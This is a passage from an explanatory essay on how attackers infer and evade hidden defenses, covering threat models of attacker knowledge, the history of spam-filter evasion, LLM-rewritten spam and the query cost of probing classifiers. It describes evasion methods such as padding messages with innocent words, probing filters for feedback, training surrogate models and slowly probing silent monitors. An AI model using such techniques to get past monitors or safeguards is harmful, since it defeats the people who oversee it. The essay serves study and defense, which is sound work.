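# How attackers infer and adapt to AI defenses they cannot see

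## What can an attacker know about a defense that is kept hidden?

When a receiving server refuses an email, the sender usually gets a notice of non-delivery, called a "bounce". If the server instead accepts the message, files a copy for an analyst and never delivers it, the sender may learn nothing. In *RFC 5321*, the technical standard for passing mail between servers, Klensin (2008) called silent dropping "extremely dangerous" because people expect mail either to arrive or to come back, but he made sending no notice the default for hostile content. The same bounce that alerts an honest sender to a wrong address can show a spammer that this version of the message did not get through.

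A hidden defense is a filter, detector or monitor whose owner has not told attackers how it works. Examples include spam filters, antivirus programs and many of the safeguards that AI companies put around chatbots. Attackers still usually know that some defense exists and what it is for, and they often find out whether it stopped them.

### What there is to keep secret

Most of these defenses contain a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. It works from features, which are measurable properties of an input, such as the presence of a word. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described two popular types of spam filter that both come down to a weight for each feature and a threshold. In the simpler type, the weight of a word is

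weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

so words that are commoner in spam get positive weights and words that are commoner in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total is above the threshold.

An invented filter looks at only two words, in a mailbox where half the mail is spam. "Prize" appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of log 8, or about 2.1. "Meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of about −1.6. If a colleague suggests a meeting about the staff prize, the weights add up to a score of about 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the filter flags this legitimate message as spam, which is a false positive. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which are spam messages that get through. With a threshold of 1,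 the colleague's message arrives, but so does any spam that scores 0.5.

Even a spam filter involves several separate secrets: which words count, how much each one weighs, where the threshold is and what mail the filter learned from. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, represents the attacker's knowledge as a list, θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the values it learned in training. An attacker can know some of these exactly, others roughly and the rest not at all.

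### Degrees of knowledge

The most knowledgeable attacker knows the system's full internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this white-box access, which includes knowledge of any added protections. Few outsiders have it, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case. Cryptographers similarly follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. An attacker with the internals of a neural network can compute its gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change the score.

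An attacker may also have a copy of the product, such as a purchased antivirus program, that they can run without being able to read its model. If the copy works offline, they can test against it as often as they like without the vendor seeing. The usual terms don't describe this case well. NIST's "gray-box" category covers people who know, say, a model's architecture but not its parameters, which is different from having a copy that can be run but not read.

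An attacker who sees only a model's responses has what NIST calls query access, which is what black-box access usually means. They submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. Biggio and Roli explain how such an attacker can train a surrogate model by gathering data similar to the defender's and labeling it with the target's answers. The attacker can then study the surrogate freely, hoping that inputs that fool it will also fool the target.

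The attacker with the least knowledge sees no responses from the defense and has to guess. Some researchers call this "zero knowledge", but Biggio and Roli rightly object that the attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it learned from both malicious and harmless programs. They must also have some idea of the kind of features it uses, because changing code that never runs does nothing against a detector that monitors how a program behaves.

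*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives one measure of how much an attacker loses by moving down this scale. The researchers ran two standard attacks on a small image classifier, 100 times each. The attack that used the classifier's internals needed about 7 queries on average, and the attack that saw only its responses needed about 63. On a version trained to resist attack, the figures were 21 and 72. Hiding the internals therefore raised the number of queries more than ninefold in the first case and a little over threefold in the second, but every attack eventually succeeded. The test used a laboratory model with no limit on queries, conditions about as favorable to the attacker as a black-box test can offer.

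Labels for what an attacker knows can mislead, so it is safer to check what the attacker actually had. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, applies "white box" to an attacker with only some information about the model or its training data, whereas NIST requires all of it. *ATHENA* (2020), which proposes a defense for image classifiers, uses "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who knows the underlying model, including its parameters, but is unaware that anyone has added a defense. That attacker knows far more than most real spammers do.

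*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders can access in practice. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% allowed no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs but showed no outputs. Only 7.7% said that the model itself was public. When asked how many queries outsiders could make, 36.5% said none, roughly 15% said fewer than 100, and about as many said there was no limit. Most of the published black-box evasion attacks compared in the paper needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

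Those respondents were recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and only 13.7% of their companies were in cybersecurity, so the percentages do not describe hidden defenses in particular. The percentages do support the team's complaint that researchers make assumptions that are too generous to the attacker.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Attackers can learn some things about a hidden defense from published material, without any contact with the target. ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists two such methods. *Search Open Technical Databases* covers attackers who read technical documents and papers, including papers by an organization's own staff, to learn how the organization uses AI. *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis* covers attackers who look for known weaknesses in the same class of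 model as the target's.

A second source of knowledge is the system's resemblance to others. Owners can do least about this one, because a company can keep its design secret and still use much the same design as everyone else. MITRE points out that organizations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on private data, so an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate. *SoK* (2024), a later survey of models that handle images as well as text, adds that defenses are shared too, so an attacker may know a widely used protection without knowing who has installed it.

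Attackers can also observe a defense's outputs, which can reveal more than the owner intends. Eykholt and colleagues recount how researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its model's outputs to the headers of the messages it scanned. The researchers sent many emails and collected enough pairs of inputs and outputs to train a surrogate model. In an outright leak, a misconfigured server at the facial recognition company Clearview AI exposed private source code and security credentials, which could have given an attacker full knowledge of the system's internals without any guesswork.

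Finally, attackers buy information about defenses from one another. AVCheck let criminals check, before releasing their malware, whether commercial antivirus programs would detect it. US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish partners, seized AVCheck and three related domains on May 27, 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to the Dutch police, it was among the most widely used services of its kind in the world (INCIBE, *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*). Customers could run these checks without alerting the antivirus companies (TechRadar, *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*), and because they were buying verdicts, they didn't need to understand how any of the antivirus engines worked.

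### Guessing, probing and being watched

Lowd and Meek distinguished two ways of using such knowledge. In what they called a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and makes educated guesses about which words look legitimate. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones the filter labels as spam. The same distinction applies to every kind of hidden defense. Passive adaptation means changing an attack based on guesses or public knowledge, while active probing means changing it based on the target's responses. Each input sent to get such a response is a probe.

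Probing generally yields better information, but the attacker has to be able to see the results, which isn't possible in some fields. For example, systems that detect intruders on a company's network do not take queries from outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) therefore treats simple changes made without access to the model as the most practical attacks in that setting.

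Whether an attacker can probe a defense depends largely on how the defense acts. The sender can notice when a blocking filter acts, for example when it refuses a request or rejects a message. A silent monitor records or reports activity without alerting the party it observes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a related category, the "invisible" system, whose ordinary users may not know whether something happened, when, why, or what changed as a result.

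Their account of Facebook's spam defenses, written with a co-author at Meta, shows how little a spammer can learn from being blocked. A post has to get past four layers, which look in turn for automation, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal patterns of activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer blocked the post. A separate component then chooses the response, which may be a ban, a removal, a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or a decision to wait and see. The same post can get different responses on different occasions. This system is very different from the textbook model, in which a single classifier returns one clear answer.

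Even a silent monitor eventually leaks some information if its reports lead to any visible consequence. The same team studied a phishing detector that showed attackers nothing directly. A determined attacker could still probe it, though slowly and at some expense, by subscribing to the security company's product, visiting their own phishing page and waiting to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

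An attacker is much worse off against a monitor with no visible consequences. Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 conference paper about a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The paper imagines a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests as cover for the one they want to hide. When this attacker had the detector's internals and a complete log of everyone's requests, the cover requests escaped detection 100% of the time and the hidden one 77% of the time. With a partial log, the figures fell to 25% and 70%. Even the partial log held nearly 25,000 requests from a single week, whereas a physician who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140 a week. The attacker also had white-box access to a detector that hospital staff would not normally be able to query, and very little of the attack would work without these assumptions.

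### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that attackers "can evade" a defense rest on four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. MITRE has moved toward separating these kinds by adding a "Technique Maturity" filter to ATLAS (Cunningham, 2026).

A laboratory result shows that an attack works on a model the researchers built or chose, with the access they gave themselves. Most of the academic literature reports results of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 20% experimented on real systems. Biggio and Roli rightly treat tests with perfect knowledge as an upper bound on the damage an attack could do, but these tests don't measure how often anyone attempts one.

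Tests on real products have realistic targets, but the attackers are still researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for example, uses a gradient-based attack but notes that a real adversary might instead make random changes and keep the best ones. The security company Kaspersky also attacked its own malware detection model. It trained a surrogate using only the model's yes-or-no answers and produced files that evaded the model. Both tests show that a skilled and patient team could evade a working product.

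Attempts seen in the wild come from real attackers, but it is hard to work out what those attackers were doing. The phishing detector in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues processed hundreds of thousands of inputs in July 2022 and marked 9,174 from the most heavily targeted domains as uncertain. The team went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The tricks were crude and included restyled company names (25 cases), blurred logos (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to defeat software that reads text in images. The team could not prove how any given page came about, and said they could be certain only by asking the attacker. The detector's uncertainty also does not show that a page fooled a victim.

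Counts of known incidents don't settle how common such attacks are. When the team searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. The attacks may be rare, or they may go unreported because defenders never notice an evasion that works perfectly.

The last and rarest kind is an attempt shown to have worked. Eykholt and colleagues take one such case from ATLAS, in which two fraudsters in China got past a facial recognition system used for tax in 2018. They made moving faces from high-definition photographs and fed them to the app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices under the false identities, which shows that the evasion succeeded. The fraudsters had no access to the model inside the app. Eykholt and colleagues describe the attack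 as closer to brute force, since the fraudsters had the app on their own phone and could apparently keep trying without penalty.

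## How did spammers adapt to filters they could not see?

Most spam filters available in 2000 relied on hand-written rules. Users had to tune the rules to their own mail, which Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues complained took time and expertise (*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, 2000).

A crude rule could still catch a lot of spam. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months writing similar rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and whenever he made the rules stricter he lost more legitimate mail.

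Spammers could also work out what the rules were. Blosser and Josephsen ran the mail servers of VHA, an alliance of American hospitals, and describe the experience in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (2004). They tried blocking particular sender addresses and, briefly, all mail from domains outside the United States. They found that some spammers were watching which messages got through and changing the ones that didn't. Blosser and Josephsen stopped writing new rules that would be obsolete within a week.

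Spammers did not have to guess the rules of SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, because anyone could read them. The program gives a message points for each rule it matches and usually flags it at five points. SpamAssassin also told users why it had flagged a message, which the blogger Jeremy Bowers (2002), in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, called "pure gold for the potential spammer".

In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues tried to measure how spammers had responded to these public rules (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*). They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam after that release came out. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for example, fell from 13% of spam to 1% once there was a rule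 against them. Some tricks survived, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

Matches to SpamAssassin's rules would probably have declined even if no spammer had known about the filter, because developers write rules against whatever spam is common at the time. Guerra and colleagues mostly interpret the declines as spammers reacting to each release, but in one of their own examples, the use of HTML code to disguise words began to decline at the end of 2003, before the rules against it came out in June 2004.

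### Scoring a message by its words

Graham's alternative was to let a program learn which words distinguish spam from legitimate mail. He did not invent this method, which *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credits to two papers from a 1998 conference. But his 2002 essay made it popular, and programmers soon wrote dozens of similar filters. By January 2004, Bayesian filters were the standard, according to *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004). They are named after Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability based on evidence.

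The textbook version, naive Bayes, starts from how common spam is overall and then adds the weight of each word:

score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words such as "click" and "here" tend to appear together.

In an invented mailbox, 80% of incoming mail is spam, so the first term is log 4, or about 1.4. One message reads "Cheap pills". "Cheap" appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, for a weight of 2.1, and "pills" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, for a weight of 3.9. The total score is 7.4, or odds of 1,600 to 1 that the message is spam. A filter that flags anything above 2.2, or odds of 9 to 1, would flag this message.

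A spammer who wants to keep both words can try to outweigh them. Suppose "Thursday" appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, giving it a weight of −1.6. Four words like that would bring the score down to 0.9, and the message would arrive. A word equally common in both kinds of mail has a weight of zero, so adding it changes nothing. The spammer therefore needs to know which words the filter associates with legitimate mail, and those depend on the mail it was trained on.

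Graham's own filter was a variation on this. It looked only at the fifteen words in a message furthest from neutral, and it counted each word's appearances in legitimate mail twice to guard against false positives. Trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. It also picked up clues he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red.

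He published all of this, including the code for the calculation, but the word counts stayed in each user's mailbox. He wrote that anyone proposing a filter should be able to say how well spammers could get past it if they "knew exactly what you were doing". For his own filter, he answered that spammers would have to make their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which he thought would severely constrain a sales pitch.

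### The first spam written against statistical filters

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that spam designed to beat Bayesian filters had begun to arrive in the previous couple of months. His filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He saw only two ways to get past it, adding innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones, and spammers were trying both.

Spammers added innocent words by inserting random dictionary words or pasting in passages from books and news articles. Most of the random words had never appeared in Graham's mail, so they counted as roughly neutral. The pasted passages resembled neither spam nor his correspondence. Many spammers also put randomly generated names in the "From" line, which made filtering easier because none of the strangers who had sent Graham legitimate mail so far were named Krystal or Louella.

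Spammers did worse when they tried to hide incriminating words. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. "Viagra" scored lower partly because Graham often wrote about spam and so received legitimate mail containing the word, while hardly anyone writes "V1agra" for an honest reason. A misspelling could work only until the filter had seen it a few times. Sending the text as a picture also failed, because the code needed to display the picture was typical of spam.

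Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting the whole message in less spammy language. Software could scramble words for them, but he wrote that rewriting a message "would take AI." The 0.3% of spam that his filter missed was mostly very short messages with a bland sentence and a link.

All of this came from one man's unusual mailbox. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the wider evidence. John Graham-Cumming, who developed POPFile, another free Bayesian filter, noticed that people's opinions about whether padding spam with innocent words worked tended to match what they sold. Two companies with non-Bayesian products said it did, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian product said it didn't.

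In 2004, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. When he could see which messages had arrived, he found a small set of words that worked, but it took 10,000 messages to a single user, which he considered impractical.

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu tested two filters in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took a very short spam message that both filters caught and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used random dictionary words and others used common English words. One filter, CRM114, caught every version. The other, SpamBayes, can also label a message "unsure". With 100 common words added, it passed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and marked the other 57 unsure. It took about four times as many random dictionary words to do comparable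 damage. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped somewhat, but it still passed 735 of the 1,000.

Graham-Cumming later summarized Wittel and Wu's result as needing only 50 common words to get past SpamBayes. That is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past, because at 50 words the filter marked 984 versions as unsure and none as legitimate. He also relayed a more serious criticism, that the test messages had minimal headers. Headers are the lines at the top of an email that record its sender, route and software, and most Bayesian filters rely on them heavily. Wittel and Wu wanted a larger test, since they had used only one message and two filters. Their result does show that a trick that defeats one statistical filter can fail completely against another. CRM114 looked at sequences of words as well as single words, which may be why the trick failed against it.

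### What guesses and feedback were worth

Lowd and Meek published the fullest study of these attacks in 2005, comparing spammers who could only guess with those who could test their guesses. They used mail from Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, where volunteers had labeled some of their own messages as spam or legitimate. They trained their filters on 500,000 labeled messages from before May 1, 2004, and tested them on 10,000 that other users received in the first eight days of May. Each filter used just under 290,000 features, including some from the message headers.

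One filter used naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight by counting that word alone. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, a figure inflated by users' labeling mistakes. At that setting, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

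They then worked out how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the spammer added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | made it look worse | made it look worse |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 words | 845 to 2,110 words |
| Informed guesses | 112 to 257 words | 149 to 735 words |
| Words found with about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
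| Words found with about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Spammers added random dictionary words to their messages to get past filters, but so many did this that by 2004 an out-of-place word had become weak evidence of spam. Adding common English words did help, but a spammer needed so many that the message would run to several pages.

Informed guesses worked much better, and the spammer could make them from public text without sending a single test message. Lowd and Meek tried four sets of guesses. The set that did best against naive Bayes needed 112 words there but 735 against maximum entropy, the most of the four. The set that did best against maximum entropy needed 149 words there but 257 against naive Bayes, again the most of the four. By these figures, a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words to be safe against both. Hiding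 the type of filter roughly doubled the padding, which made the spammer's task harder but did little to prevent the attack.

Feedback was worth far more. It cut the number of words to 29 for naive Bayes and to 9 for maximum entropy, although finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. Whether that is expensive depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek reckoned that 100,000 tests would be a reasonable price for getting 10 million messages delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. (A separate paper by the pair contains proofs about a related problem, how to get one message through with the fewest changes.)

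The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to beat with feedback. It gave a few features very large weights, and its single most innocent-looking feature supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version of the maximum entropy filter with smaller weights, and attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words. This version was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary spam.

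No spammer took part in this research. In the active tests, the attacker could send thousands of near-identical messages without having the account closed, and the filter never changed. Lowd and Meek calculated the number of words for the guesses from typical word weights, so the table indicates rough scale more than it predicts results for real mail.

### Why retraining worked

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Retraining works because a word suggests that mail is legitimate only while spammers rarely use it. In the invented mailbox above, "Thursday" appeared in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. If spammers add it until it appears in 30% of spam, retraining changes its weight from −1.6 to log 6, or about +1.8. Adding four such words would then make a message look much more like spam.

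To test this, Lowd and Meek disguised each spam message by adding up to 100 words from lists of 1,000 that the active attacks had found. The original naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the original maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then retrained each filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam was disguised in the same way. Both filters recovered almost completely, blocking at worst 0.15% less spam than before the attack.

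The test made the defender's job easier by having the spammer keep using the same list of words after the filter had learned from it. A real spammer might have found a new list. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. The defender also needs correct labels for the new spam, which usually come from users who have already received it.

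Retraining a filter on spam that contains common words can also hurt legitimate mail, because legitimate messages use words like "Thursday" too. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The share of flagged messages that were actually spam dropped from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested treating very common words as neutral because spammers can easily guess them.

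Graham-Cumming then tried a new attack of his own, flooding a filter's training data with junk. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. He concluded that the whole family of attacks was real "but either impractical or defeatable", as long as defenders retrained their filters and gave spammers no feedback.

### Did filters have to be personal?

Graham had put more faith in calculating the probabilities separately for each user, as he proposed in both *Will Filters Kill Spam?* and his first essay. He received a lot of mail containing "Lisp", a programming language, and no spam that did, so the word acted as "a kind of password" for reaching him. A spammer could not know that, and the word would be useless for reaching anyone else.

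He described one spam advertisement that got through his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", which are also programming languages, and "morris", the name of a friend. For most people those words would have been neutral, and the filter would probably have blocked the message.

Personal filters also reduce what a spammer gains from probing. A spammer who sends 60,000 test messages to a shared filter learns how to reach everyone behind it, but the same effort against a personal filter reaches only one person. Wittel and Wu similarly wrote that spammers would find it easier to attack an organization where everybody had the same filter. Lowd and Meek tested shared filters because they had too few labeled messages per user to train personal ones, so their results are weak evidence of how Graham's personal filters would have fared.

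Evidence on how much personalization mattered in practice is mixed. *Spam filter analysis*, a 2004 comparison, found that Bayesian filters performed drastically worse when one filter served a whole internet provider. Blosser and Josephsen expected trouble when they installed a single Bayesian filter for more than 2,000 accounts at VHA in 2003, but for over a year it blocked an estimated 98% to 99% of spam. Users reported only two business messages that the filter itself had blocked by mistake.

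Spammers tried to get past VHA's filter by padding their messages, misspelling words and sending tiny messages with little but a link. The tiny messages were the hardest for the filter to catch, but each version worked at most once, because its link immediately became evidence of spam. The filter refused messages at the moment of delivery, so spammers could learn which ones it blocked. Blosser and Josephsen worried that someone might use these refusals to train a filter of their own, but they did not see anyone succeed.

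Users of the shared filter forwarded the spam that reached them, and one administrator spent about four hours a week correcting the filter, usually with 15 to 20 new messages a day. The filter caught an estimated 98% to 99% of spam. That estimate comes from logs, inspection and users' reports, so it may miss spam that nobody forwarded. Some people got 99.9% from personal filters, so the shared filter let through about ten times as much spam. Still, with daily corrections it held up against real spammers, so personalization seems to have been helpful but not necessary.

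### The collapse that did not come

Many people expected statistical filters to fail quickly. Bowers made the most definite prediction, writing in November 2002 that they would stop working less than a year after wide deployment. In a follow-up post, *Arms Race*, he shortened this to three months from the time a major internet provider adopted them for hundreds of thousands of mailboxes.

He made a good argument that spammers would train their own Bayesian filters on freely available mail and keep rewriting each message until it passed. The messages would then look so ordinary that no other filter could catch them either, and people would have to open each one to find out what it was. He thought defenders were wrong to fight spam rather than spammers, because spammers adapt.

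Four years later, the filters were still working, and Bowers wrote "I Was Wrong" in *The War On Spam*. Blosser and Josephsen mention an Australian internet provider with 150,000 mailboxes, slightly below the scale Bowers had named, where a shared Bayesian filter was about 95% effective and had no reported false positives in six months.

Bowers was right that spammers would adapt, but wrong that whatever beat one filter would beat them all, as Wittel and Wu's tests of CRM114 and SpamBayes had shown. He also overestimated spammers, and had never seen one try the attack he would have used himself. He reasoned that anyone clever enough to defeat the filters could find better-paid, legal work, but he still doubted that filters could withstand that attack. If he was right, the filters' good record partly reflects the attackers' lack of skill and is a poor guide to how the filters would do against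 better ones.

Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam so unprofitable that "the spammers will actually stop sending it", but they have not stopped. In 2026, Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute.

### Spam rewritten by AI

In 2003, Graham counted on the labor of rewriting each message in ordinary language to hold spammers back. Language models have since removed that obstacle. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, to reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught, at a cost of about 0.17 cents per message. SpamAssassin missed 9.4% of the reworded messages when the original headers were in place and 73.7% when most of the headers were removed. Replacing individual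 spammy words with milder ones got at most 0.4% through.

The paper's abstract reports the 73.7%, but that figure is less informative than the 9.4%. With the headers removed, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before anyone reworded it, and the 73.7% comes from only 137 messages. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the filter ran on its default settings. The 9.4% is closer to what a spammer would face, and it supports Graham's 2002 prediction that making the headers look innocent would probably be harder than making the text look innocent.

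*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) describes a study by the security company Barracuda with researchers at Columbia and the University of Chicago, which found that spammers used AI to generate 51% of spam. Asaf Cidon of Columbia was not worried about this as long as the spam remained text.

Google has responded with language models of its own. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* described a model trained on phishing, malware and spam that blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Another model acts as a "supervisor" for the existing defenses. 9to5Google (2024) reported that when those defenses flag a risky message, this model evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses the protection to apply. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that Google had also made one part of Gmail's filter public by releasing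 RETVec, which turns text into numbers for a classifier, as open source.

Google's account of the contest in 2026 is mostly about speed. Its security documentation for business customers says that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A filter that learned only from last month's attacks would be badly out of date, a problem that Lowd and Meek proposed to solve with frequent retraining. Gmail's users depend on its spam checks, which failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes on January 24, 2026, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). Affected users saw a banner warning that their messages had not been scanned.

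Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure has barely changed in a decade, but it has not always measured the same thing. Van Allen's 2015 article *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* gave it in the headline, but the text said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam, which also depends on how much legitimate mail people get. A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam could not stop 20% more of the same spam, so Google's improvement in 2024 must refer to something else, perhaps a larger volume. Even if Gmail does block 99.9% of spam, a filter that blocks ten million messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day, would still let through about 14 million a day.

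## How much does a yes-or-no answer give away?

A spammer who sends a test message to their own account learns only whether it arrived. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if one was more likely. When a filter blocks 99 of every 100 test messages, each test yields only about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the expected one.

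Suppose a filter has 10,000 weights, each independent of the others and equally likely to take any of 256 values. Each weight takes 8 bits to specify, so the whole filter takes 80,000 bits, and there are 2^80,000 possible filters. N yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^N filters, so an attacker who wants to be certain of every weight needs at least 80,000 answers, however cleverly they choose their tests. If only one test in 100 gets through, they need roughly a million.

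An attacker has less to learn about a real filter than this, because its weights are not independent and some values are more likely than others. Anyone can guess, for example, that "prize" counts against a message. Different weights can also produce the same decisions, as when every weight and the threshold are doubled, so an attacker who only wants to copy the filter's decisions has even less to learn.

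Most attackers don't need a copy of the filter. If one in 50 disguised versions of a spam message gets through, a spammer who tries versions at random needs 50 tests on average to get one through. Those tests give the spammer only about 7 bits of information, so they still know almost nothing about the filter's 10,000 weights.

### Learning just enough

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this difference into a mathematical problem. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it accepts, and can submit any other input and see its label. The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how much worse an input is than the one they would ideally send:

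a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

For a spammer, x* is the message with the best sales pitch and x is an altered version of it. |xᵢ − xᵢ*| is how far the spammer has changed feature i, and aᵢ is how much changing that feature by one unit hurts the spammer. Removing the product's name would hurt more than removing most other words.

The attacker wants the lowest-cost input that the classifier accepts. Finding it may take too many queries, so Lowd and Meek allow an approximation factor, k. If the lowest cost is 10, a factor of 2 lets the attacker settle for any accepted input that costs up to 20. Lowd and Meek count a type of classifier as learnable in this sense if some method always succeeds with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features n, like n² or n³. If the number of queries grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ, the attack soon becomes impractical as features are added.

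Their two main theorems are about linear classifiers, which include spam filters based on word weights and a threshold. If the features are continuous, meaning that they can take any numerical value, the attacker can get within a factor of 1+ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.01, for example, the attacker's cost is at most 1% above the minimum. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes only a few more queries per feature.

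The attacker does so well because the score and the effort of changing the input are both simple sums. The attacker can therefore use the least effort by changing only the feature that lowers the score most for the effort involved, until the classifier accepts the input. This requires a feature that the attacker can change as far as they like, which is often unrealistic.

If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, the attacker can change each one only once and usually has to combine several changes. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can still succeed with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that every change counts equally. In their test on spam filters, the worst result used 1.5 times the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words. These figures exclude the 16% to 28% of attempts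 in which the attacker never found a word that made a difference.

Fully learning a filter with yes-or-no features can be much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding that combination is like choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up to an exact total. The attacker in the theorem can get a message through with few changes without solving this problem.

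For classifiers in general, it is hard even to find an accepted input close to what the attacker wants to send. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts only two inputs. The attacker already has one, but the other is much closer to what they want. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and the attacker can find the closer one only by luck or by trying them all. Almost every answer is the "no" they expected, so it carries almost no information.

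An attacker can identify some simple rules from relatively few answers. Suppose a filter flags a message only if it meets every condition on a secret list. An attacker who has one flagged message and n features to consider must distinguish between 2ⁿ possible lists, which takes at least n yes-or-no answers. Lowd and Meek showed that n answers are enough.

### Evading a classifier without mapping it

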